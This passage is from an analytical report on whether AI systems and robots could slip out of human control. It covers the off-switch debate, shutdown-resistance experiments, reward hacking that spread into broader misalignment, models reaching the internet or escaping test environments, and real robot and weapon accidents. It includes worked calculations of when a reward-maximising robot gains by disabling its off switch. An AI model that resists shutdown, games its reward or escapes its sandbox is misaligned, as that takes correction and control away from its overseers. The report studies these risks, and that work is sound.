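3. They would have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
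5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply holds for a robot fetching one cup of coffee, but not for one that has to keep an office supplied all year. The fourth is more convincing for a single robot than for software that can run on thousands of machines. LeCun gave no evidence for the fifth, and Yoshua Bengio pointed out that defensive robots might have the wrong objectives too. The second and third replies, which are the important ones, assume that competent designers will include safeguards and keep the ability to change the objective.

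Zador objected that killing people would be a bad plan for any robot that wasn't omnipotent, because people would retaliate. An omnipotent robot would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared a coffee robot that kills people to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador's point is a fair reason to expect less violence than in the films, but people would still have lost control of a robot if a force field kept them from its off switch.

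LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes. Russell answered that companies build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and he cited LeCun's own account of Facebook. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and about two years earlier it had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun thought the story unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared.

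By then the two agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that designers must therefore be able to update a machine's objective. But LeCun doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity with a bad objective that nobody could change. "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," LeCun wrote. Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed. That is a good counterexample to LeCun's sentence as written, but it doesn't show how a single engineering mistake could threaten humanity. Many companies burned and sold fossil fuels for decades because it was profitable, which looks more like harm from economic pressure.

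Bengio said the dispute was about whether people can handle machines whose values do not match their own. He wasn't sure they can, though it seemed reasonable to him to think they would be able to in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. He also worried about greedy people releasing dangerous AI, and thought that more powerful systems would leave less time to notice a mistake and react. This last concern matters for the Facebook example, in which the company had years to change its mind.

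### The coffee robot in numbers

A few invented numbers show what each side gets right. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. It can disable the switch first, at a cost of 0.01 for the time this takes. Its expected rewards are

leave the switch alone: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

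A robot that maximises expected reward disables the switch, because doing so increases its expected reward by 0.04. The designer can remove this advantage by adding any penalty above 0.04 for disabling the switch. With a penalty of 0.05, the expected reward for disabling it is 0.94, compared with 0.95 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. This one-line penalty is the kind of safeguard term LeCun had in mind.

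The fix can fail if the other numbers change, however. The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance of shutdown multiplied by the reward exceeds the cost plus the penalty. Suppose the robot starts to behave oddly and the chance that somebody switches it off rises to 10%. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.90 and disabling it is worth 0.94, so the penalty fails just when people most need the switch. The penalty also fails if the chance stays at 5% but the coffee is for an important guest and earns a reward of 2. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1.90, and disabling it is worth 1.94.

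*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reports a similar threshold in a simulation. A learner earns one reward for its own activity and another for serving the requests of an overseer, the "mother", who interrupts it. When the reward for serving the mother falls below about 0.82 of the reward for its own activity, the learner does better by switching her off. The reward for serving her would therefore have to grow with the learner's other rewards, as the penalty would in the coffee example.

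A designer could choose an enormous penalty, which would solve the problem of changing numbers but apply only to the actions the designer had listed. If the robot could keep everyone from the switch by locking the kitchen door, and doing so took 0.02 off its reward, it would expect 0.98 and incur no penalty. Banning door-locking would leave other options, such as hiding or asking a colleague to distract the person. Russell's side concludes that designers would have to foresee every case. LeCun's side can reply that they only need to catch each new case while they can still change the objective. That is probably safe for a coffee robot. The risk grows as machines become more capable, because the first unforeseen case might stop people from making the next correction.

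### Do most goals lead to self-preservation?

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps achieve its assigned goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the idea, arguing that certain aims are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. If this is right, many different mistakes in specifying a system's objective could lead to much the same dangerous behaviour.

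Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies two gaps in this argument. First, a machine may have many goals. Staying switched on may help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so its behaviour depends on all of its goals and how much each one counts. Second, the argument needs to cover situations in which carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin most of what a machine might be trying to achieve, at least if it cared at all about human welfare.

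Both objections apply to the coffee robot, which has a single goal and loses nothing if the office burns down after the coffee arrives. The example does show, as Russell intended, that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a survival instinct. But it is much weaker evidence that real machines are likely to have such narrow goals.

Mathematical versions of the argument have a similar problem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the press of their shutdown button, even when doing so interferes with their other goals. Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on whether anybody has asked the agent to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has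 gone wrong, so a machine that cares about the outcome should take it into account.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took another approach, assuming that a machine is equally likely to learn any objective that fits its training. They showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those objectives favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible for modern AI, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. This is a good objection to treating all the objectives as equally likely, but experiments are needed to find out whether models respect shutdown requests in new situations as reliably as they respect property.

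### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell thinks designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he proposed that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and that it should start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. Such a robot could benefit from having an off switch, because a person who reaches for the switch may know that the robot is about to do something bad.

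*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person it can only estimate. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero. A rational person stops the action only when its value is negative, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

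*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the result with Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. An assistant that is more confident of Alice's approval, with a range of −10 to 90, gains much less from asking, because asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40.

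That small margin matters when people make mistakes. Suppose that, with probability e, Alice gives the wrong answer or the assistant mishears. Asking is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e to the unsure assistant and 40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e to the confident one.

| | Unsure assistant | Confident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible value of the booking | −40 to 60 | −10 to 90 |
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Ask first, with no errors | 18 | 40.5 |
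| Error rate above which asking no longer pays | 31% | 1.2% |

The confident assistant would stop asking if it expected even one or two wrong answers in a hundred. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Sometimes a robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that a machine will wrongly treat competent adults the same way.

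The model has other limits, some of which its creators pointed out. A robot that is too uncertain about what people want becomes useless, because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. If it can learn what people want in some other way, it may do better by disabling the switch, finding out, and then deciding for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that knows things the person does not. Even when it is helping a perfectly rational person, this AI sometimes avoids shutdown, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make it defer less.

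Neth adds that under some reasonable ways of making decisions, a machine isn't guaranteed a reason to seek more information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case might avoid asking because the answer could mislead it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) deals with a machine that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference, as the coffee robot does. The robot treats the 5% chance of shutdown like the chance of a lightning strike, and has no reason to think that the person pressing the switch might be right.

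Building a machine with the right kind of uncertainty is difficult in practice. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these theoretical models. Developers train such systems on examples and rewards, then have to find out what the systems have learned.

### What trained systems have learned

Some of the best evidence that one mistake can have wide effects comes from fine-tuning, in which developers give a trained model further training on a narrower set of examples. Researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models also began to misbehave in areas unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) concludes that this training erodes the internal structures that keep the models' behaviour aligned. The researchers chose the insecure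 code deliberately, but a company could train a model on bad code by accident, and that single mistake could lead to many kinds of misbehaviour.

Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary commercial training, using some of Anthropic's real programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, a behaviour known as reward hacking, and then became misaligned more broadly, including working against the people overseeing it. The researchers had first taught the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment does not measure how often this would happen without that step. Still, the reward had only one flaw, and the rest of the bad behaviour developed without anyone rewarding it.

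When the training instructions in the same experiment treated cheating as acceptable for that task, the model still cheated, but it was much less likely to misbehave in other ways. The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, expects this remedy to carry over to more capable models, though not fully to a sufficiently advanced intelligence. This gives LeCun's side some support, since researchers found the problem and then a simple way to reduce it. But a sensible designer would hardly have thought to include this safeguard term from the start.

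Developers have also seen unintended behaviour outside such experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access to the model while developing better tests and training.

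Tests of whether models resist shutdown have drawn the most criticism. In what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

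Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about catastrophes. They come from a single study of one harmless task, and most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one model. The models had also been told to finish a job and had no reason to think that the shutdown was anything other than an interruption. When a team at Google DeepMind later repeated the test with three leading models and explained exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the models.

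This is strong evidence that the models weren't showing a will to survive. They seem to have been trying to finish their maths problems, and they stopped when somebody clarified the priorities. But Russell's coffee robot has no will to survive either. In both cases an ordinary task gave a machine a reason to keep going, and people had to notice the ambiguity before they could fix it. They have plenty of time to do that in a maths test. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones can work by themselves for much longer.

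It is also hard to tell what a model is aiming at. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research has shown this text does not always reflect a model's actual goals. Most of this evidence comes from software rather than robots. A robot can hurt people while pursuing a much simpler objective. A Unitree robot injured someone while trying to recover from a fall, though that was a malfunction.

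### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

An incident at OpenAI tested several of these arguments. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet while working on a search task that was supposed to be entirely offline. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. The September incident was the company's second of this kind in three months. In July, models running without their usual safety guardrails had escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

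The September model had been given an ordinary task. It was supposed to find some information, and it kept trying when its search tool returned nothing useful. The case is awkward for LeCun's side because the model's reward already included a safeguard term. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI said that the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty in training makes a behaviour rarer over many attempts, so one incident does not prove it useless, but a penalty applied after the model has reached the internet cannot undo what the model did there.

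The incident also gives some support to people who expect an accident to need several errors. In arguing that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong because of a gap in the network restrictions. The monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The unwanted behaviour did not need a chain of mistakes, but it depended on a gap in a separate safeguard to reach the outside world. Because people could still stop the model, this was not a loss of control in the sense used here.

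Business Standard reports that after the July breach, OpenAI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the services still connected to its training systems. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* adds that OpenAI's limits on what an agent can reach must now hold even when the agent is trying to get around them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, describes a central control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control works independently of the job, so a badly designed experiment should not be able to disable it.

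OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while the pause was still in force. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a large part of the product for a company that sells AI to do long pieces of work, so OpenAI cannot simply train it away.

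## What do real accidents with robots and automated weapons show?

Factories have used robots for more than sixty years and armies have used automated weapons for decades, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how these machines hurt people. Investigators only sometimes find a long chain of errors behind an accident, and many of those errors were connected or had been in place for months. This suggests that harm doesn't usually require a long chain of unrelated errors.

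### Deaths and injuries at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, or about three every two years. Layne identified them by searching a government census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then reading the matching descriptions. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, and at least 24 happened during maintenance. The true total is probably higher, because some descriptions were too short to mention a robot.

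Many of these deaths required only a machine with power and a person within reach. In one case that Layne describes, an injection-moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In another, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to clear debris from it. In both cases, nobody had properly shut off and locked out the power.

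Layne reports 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, but gives no death rate per robot. The risk per robot has probably fallen, because the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, though installations may have grown more slowly in American factories than elsewhere.

Injury claims also fell in Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) report that the yearly number dropped by 51% over the period, which they partly attribute to new safety standards. Of the 1,076 claims they found, 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work, and one led to death benefits. But "robot-related" is a broad label. In 202 of the claims the robot had no power, and many injuries were strains from lifting parts or equipment.

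Other official figures are also totals, and nobody can tell from them how dangerous the work was without knowing how many hours people spent near robots. Suresh and colleagues mention 77 incidents with severe injuries that US employers reported to the federal workplace regulator from 2015 to 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, the study of those reports, recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019.

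### The death of Robert Williams

In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker in Michigan. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Williams had entered the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says instead that the robot was fetching parts too slowly, and that Williams was getting one himself when its arm hit him in the head. The two accounts also give dates a day apart. Layne adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found the body for another half an hour.

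The family said that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer, Litton, to pay $10 million, and Litton settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton blamed Ford for not sending Williams to the training that Litton provided, and for letting him into the area while the lockout, which should have made it safe to enter, was off. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court refused to let Litton recover the money from Ford, but it did so for reasons of contract law, so the appeal courts never had to decide whether Litton's account was true.

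If every allegation was correct, the storage system malfunctioned, the robot gave no warning, the lockout was off, and Williams had no training. These failures were connected. According to the court, Williams was standing in the robot's path because of the malfunction. The lockout and the training would both have depended on how Ford ran the site. Failures in maintenance deaths are connected in general, because a breakdown brings people inside the fence that normally protects them.

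Six years later, the US public health agency had apparently not heard of the case, because CDC (1985) described a more recent death as the first documented robot fatality in the country. That worker had walked into a die-casting robot's work area without shutting off the power. The barrier was probably better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry, and nobody seemed to have noticed that the robot could trap a person against a fixed pole.

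### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify what its radar detects and recommend targets to a crew. On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the two crew members aboard.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, in line with their rules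 of engagement.

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors:

1. The computer's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the threat from Iraq.
2. The rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
3. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.
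4. The battery was operating on its own, with a poor view of the wider airspace, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.
5. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes in use.
6. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
7. The planners of the return routes had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.
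8. The instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. This looks like the long chain of events that sceptics about accidental takeover have in mind. If the eight factors had been independent, each with a 10% chance of occurring on a given flight, all eight would have coincided once in 100 million flights.

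But seven of the eight were standing conditions, which were in place before the Tornado started its descent and would have applied to other friendly aircraft approaching the same battery that night. Some were also linked. The board thought the missing communications equipment might explain both why the battery had trouble getting the IFF codes and why it knew so little about nearby aircraft. Even the Tornado's fault may have lasted for the whole mission, since the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge.

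The military also knew about part of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. This counts against Rodney Brooks's expectation that engineers will correct dangerous faults from one machine to the next, because engineers can find a fault without anyone correcting it.

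Later in the war, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after misclassifying the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents, so nobody can reliably count the errors behind this shootdown. The board did find weaknesses common to Patriots. The system ran largely by itself, which would suit a heavy missile attack, and its operators had learned to trust it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded the officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

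The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in the war. This matches the Defense Science Board's count of nine engagements against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft (2 of 11). Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriots fired on roughly one flight in 20,000. An 18% error rate is a poor record for decisions to fire. The much lower rate per flight shows that the conditions for a mistake rarely came together, but with some 60 Patriot units monitoring the sky, there were millions of chances for one.

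### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) pieces together a timeline from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were side by side, heading for a crosswalk that the pedestrian had entered against the signal. The times are relative to the moment the taxi hit her.

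- **7.9 seconds before:** She stepped into the crosswalk. While she crossed the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.
- **4.8 seconds before:** The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might collide.
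- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hit her. Within a second the taxi's software was no longer tracking her reliably.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She entered the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead. Braking at that moment would have avoided any contact, but the command to brake came half a second later.
- **Impact:** The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and a front wheel ran over her. The software classified the crash as a side impact.
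- **1.8 seconds after:** The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then started to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.
- **8.8 seconds after:** The taxi came to rest.

The accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. Koopman replies that other people's bad driving is a normal part of traffic and that a driverless car has to handle it.

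The taxi itself went wrong in at least five ways. It did not anticipate that the woman might end up in its lane, it braked late, it misdiagnosed the crash, a mapping error contributed to its setting off again, and it did not need anyone's approval to move. The software diagnosed the impact using tracking data from just before it, when it had largely lost track of the woman. The wrong diagnosis then led the taxi to pull over. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging altogether.

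The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The taxi pulled over as a safety measure, to get out of traffic. It slowed to a stop only after the pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip and the software registered that the taxi was not moving properly. This safeguard did not depend on recognising a pedestrian. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

### The Unitree G1

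In February 2026 a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, fell over and kicked someone in the nose while trying to stand up, causing heavy bleeding. The usual explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the footage. He wrote that the robot's training had taught it to do "whatever it takes" to stand up after a fall, according to Futurism. Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company, so his explanation is an outsider's opinion and possibly a competitor's.

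Chen's explanation is still plausible. A reward for standing up that ignored the people nearby would be a small version of the mistake in Stuart Russell's coffee robot example. If Chen is right, that omission and a person standing too close were enough to cause the injury.

Unitree's larger H1 had a similar accident in 2025. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), badly tuned balancing software made the robot thrash during a test. The robot knocked over the computer that was controlling it, and people had to cut the power completely to stop it. The fault that caused the thrashing may therefore also have removed one way to stop it.

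Such accidents have continued as humanoids appear in public more often. The AI Incident Database lists a June 2026 show in Xinjiang where a robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the stomach. The entry lists remote operation among the systems that may have been involved, so a person's mistake could have caused the kick. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) describes robots "losing control", hitting barriers and breaking at the waist that August. These were malfunctions as this report uses the term.

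### How many errors did it take?

| Case | What went wrong | Were the failures independent? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, 1979 | Up to four failures, some disputed | No. The malfunction probably brought Williams into the robot's path | Williams died, and the robot kept working until somebody found him |
| Patriot, 2003 | Eight factors for the Tornado, uncertain for the F/A-18 | Partly. Most were standing conditions and some were linked | The missiles destroyed the aircraft, and the batteries remained under command |
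| Cruise, 2023 | At least five failures, after another driver hit the pedestrian | Mostly not. Several followed from losing track of her | The taxi stopped itself after about 20 feet |
| Unitree G1, 2026 | Perhaps one flaw in training, with a person in reach | Unknown | The reported harm was a single kick |

These counts partly depend on how thoroughly each accident was investigated, so they don't show that a humanoid needs fewer errors to hurt someone than a missile battery does. The British board had the wreckage, a flight recorder and witnesses from two countries. The Cruise reports run to 195 pages. The explanation of the Unitree accident comes from a social media post, and a full inquiry would very likely find more causes, such as the lack of a barrier.

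A more useful question is how much still had to go wrong on the day. For the Tornado, it was at most one electrical fault and an ordinary descent. For the taxi, it was another driver's crash, which is rare for any one car but common in a city. An accident can therefore have a long list of causes and still have been fairly likely beforehand, especially if the causes share an origin.

### Why such accidents happen

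The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the mistakes that operators make just before the accident. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers create much earlier and which can go unnoticed for years. The Patriot crew's decision to fire was an active failure, while the broad missile criteria and the lack of equipment were latent conditions. The holes do not simply open at random, because one management decision can put a hole in several slices.

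Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed a more pessimistic theory in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, after studying the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Adding safeguards can make matters worse by creating new interactions. The Cruise accident fits this theory well, since the taxi dragged the pedestrian during a safety manoeuvre that began a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The theory is less useful for explaining the death of Williams, who was in the path of a heavy machine that nobody had switched off.

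Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to treating accidents as chains of events. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Designers identify the constraints a system must obey, such as "do not fire at friendly aircraft". They then work out who or what enforces each one, from the software up to the generals, and whether each controller gets enough feedback to do so. Every controller, human or automatic, relies on a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong, and they can happen even when every component works as designed.

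The taxi is almost a textbook example. Its brakes, motor and steering worked, but its software represented the crash as a side impact with nobody under the car. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Leveson supervised, applies STAMP to the Tornado shootdown. McCarthy identifies three hazards: a friendly aircraft was in range, nobody identified it correctly, and the battery fired. The first is unavoidable when aircraft and missiles defend the same area, so safety depended on controlling the other two.

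McCarthy also describes Leveson's criticism that ordinary risk calculations often treat the events that start an accident as independent. Leveson argues that systems tend to drift towards greater risk over time, for reasons that affect many parts at once. Analysts can use STAMP to work out how an accident might happen and what would prevent it, but not to estimate how likely it is.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations have a more hopeful view. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations run complex, tightly coupled systems with so few disasters. These organisations train constantly, have people check each other's work, and treat small errors as warnings. They also let junior staff stop an operation that looks dangerous, so even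 a low-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt a landing.

By that standard, the Patriot units and Cruise did badly. The Patriot crew had practised for generic threats but not for false alarms, and the Pentagon had tolerated a known fault in IFF. Cruise allowed its taxi to move without human approval after it hit a person. The fall in Ohio's injury claims suggests that people can learn to work more safely with robots. But high-reliability organisations learn from frequent practice and small mistakes. A carrier crew may handle dozens of landings a day, while nobody can rehearse a robot takeover in full and improve after each attempt.

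### What the record says about a takeover

The accident record is good evidence that robots can do serious harm after only a few errors, some of which may have been in place for a long time. The record includes no takeovers, so it is much weaker evidence about them.

The absence of robot takeovers so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Factories have used industrial robots for about 65 years. If the chance of a takeover had been 4.5% in each of those years, the chance of getting through all 65 without one would still have been 0.955⁶⁵, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the record can therefore only just rule out a risk of 4.5% a year, which would add up to 37% over a decade. Nobody seriously thinks that early factory robots such as the Unimate posed such a risk, but the record alone cannot rule out anything lower. Even this limit applies to future robots only if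 they are like past ones.

The accidents also required a much shorter failure than a loss of control would. Most of the harm took seconds, so a safeguard only had to fail briefly. For people to lose control of a robot, the failure has to continue after they notice it and try to intervene. In the four main cases, no machine kept going after someone gave it a stop command. The H1 accident came closest to testing this. The robot had knocked over the computer controlling it, and it stopped when people cut the power.

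## What would turn a malfunction into a takeover?

For an accident like the Unitree kick to become a takeover, there would have to be enough machines to matter, they would have to act together, and people would have to be unable to stop them. The machines would also have to keep running without people to supply power, make repairs and build replacements. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar path, in which a first failure spreads, attempts to intervene fail, and society cannot recover from the damage. They stress that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. Some of the conditions for a takeover have changed much more than others since Brooks, Singer and Winfield made their arguments between 2002 and 2014.

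### Enough machines

There are several times as many robots now as when Brooks gave his Salon interview in 2002. *World Robotics 2003* (2004), a survey by a UN commission and the International Federation of Robotics, gave a minimum of 770,000 working industrial robots and a possible total of well over a million. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number at about five million at the end of 2025. A Bulgarian report, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), gives the federation's more exact count of 5.08 million.

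| | 2002 | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 770,000 to over 1 million | 5.08 million (end of 2025) |
| Industrial robots installed or sold in a year | 68,600 | about 603,000 (2025) |
| Humanoid robots shipped | a few research machines | over 13,000 (2025), over 38,000 (January to September 2026) |

Five million industrial robots is about one for every 1,600 people. Most are arms bolted to a factory floor, which can hurt people nearby but can't move around.

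Humanoids matter more here because they can walk and use tools made for people, but they are still rare. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026. More than 60% of those were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, or roughly 4,000 robots in total. The table's 2025 figure comes from the research firm Omdia, as reported by Fortune (2026), and its 2026 figure comes from Counterpoint, as reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

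A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoid shipments in the same six months and put industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Its commercial category may include robots that dance in shopping centres. Either way, few humanoids do regular factory work. Таралеж reports that carmakers testing them usually have fewer than ten. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes big companies' work with the Walker S2, made by the Chinese firm UBTECH, as pilots, and Airbus calls its own use of the robot early concept testing.

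These numbers could be much higher in a few years. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoid shipments by 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Even if both forecasts are too high, the scarcity of robots limits the risk only temporarily.

### What the Beijing half-marathon measures

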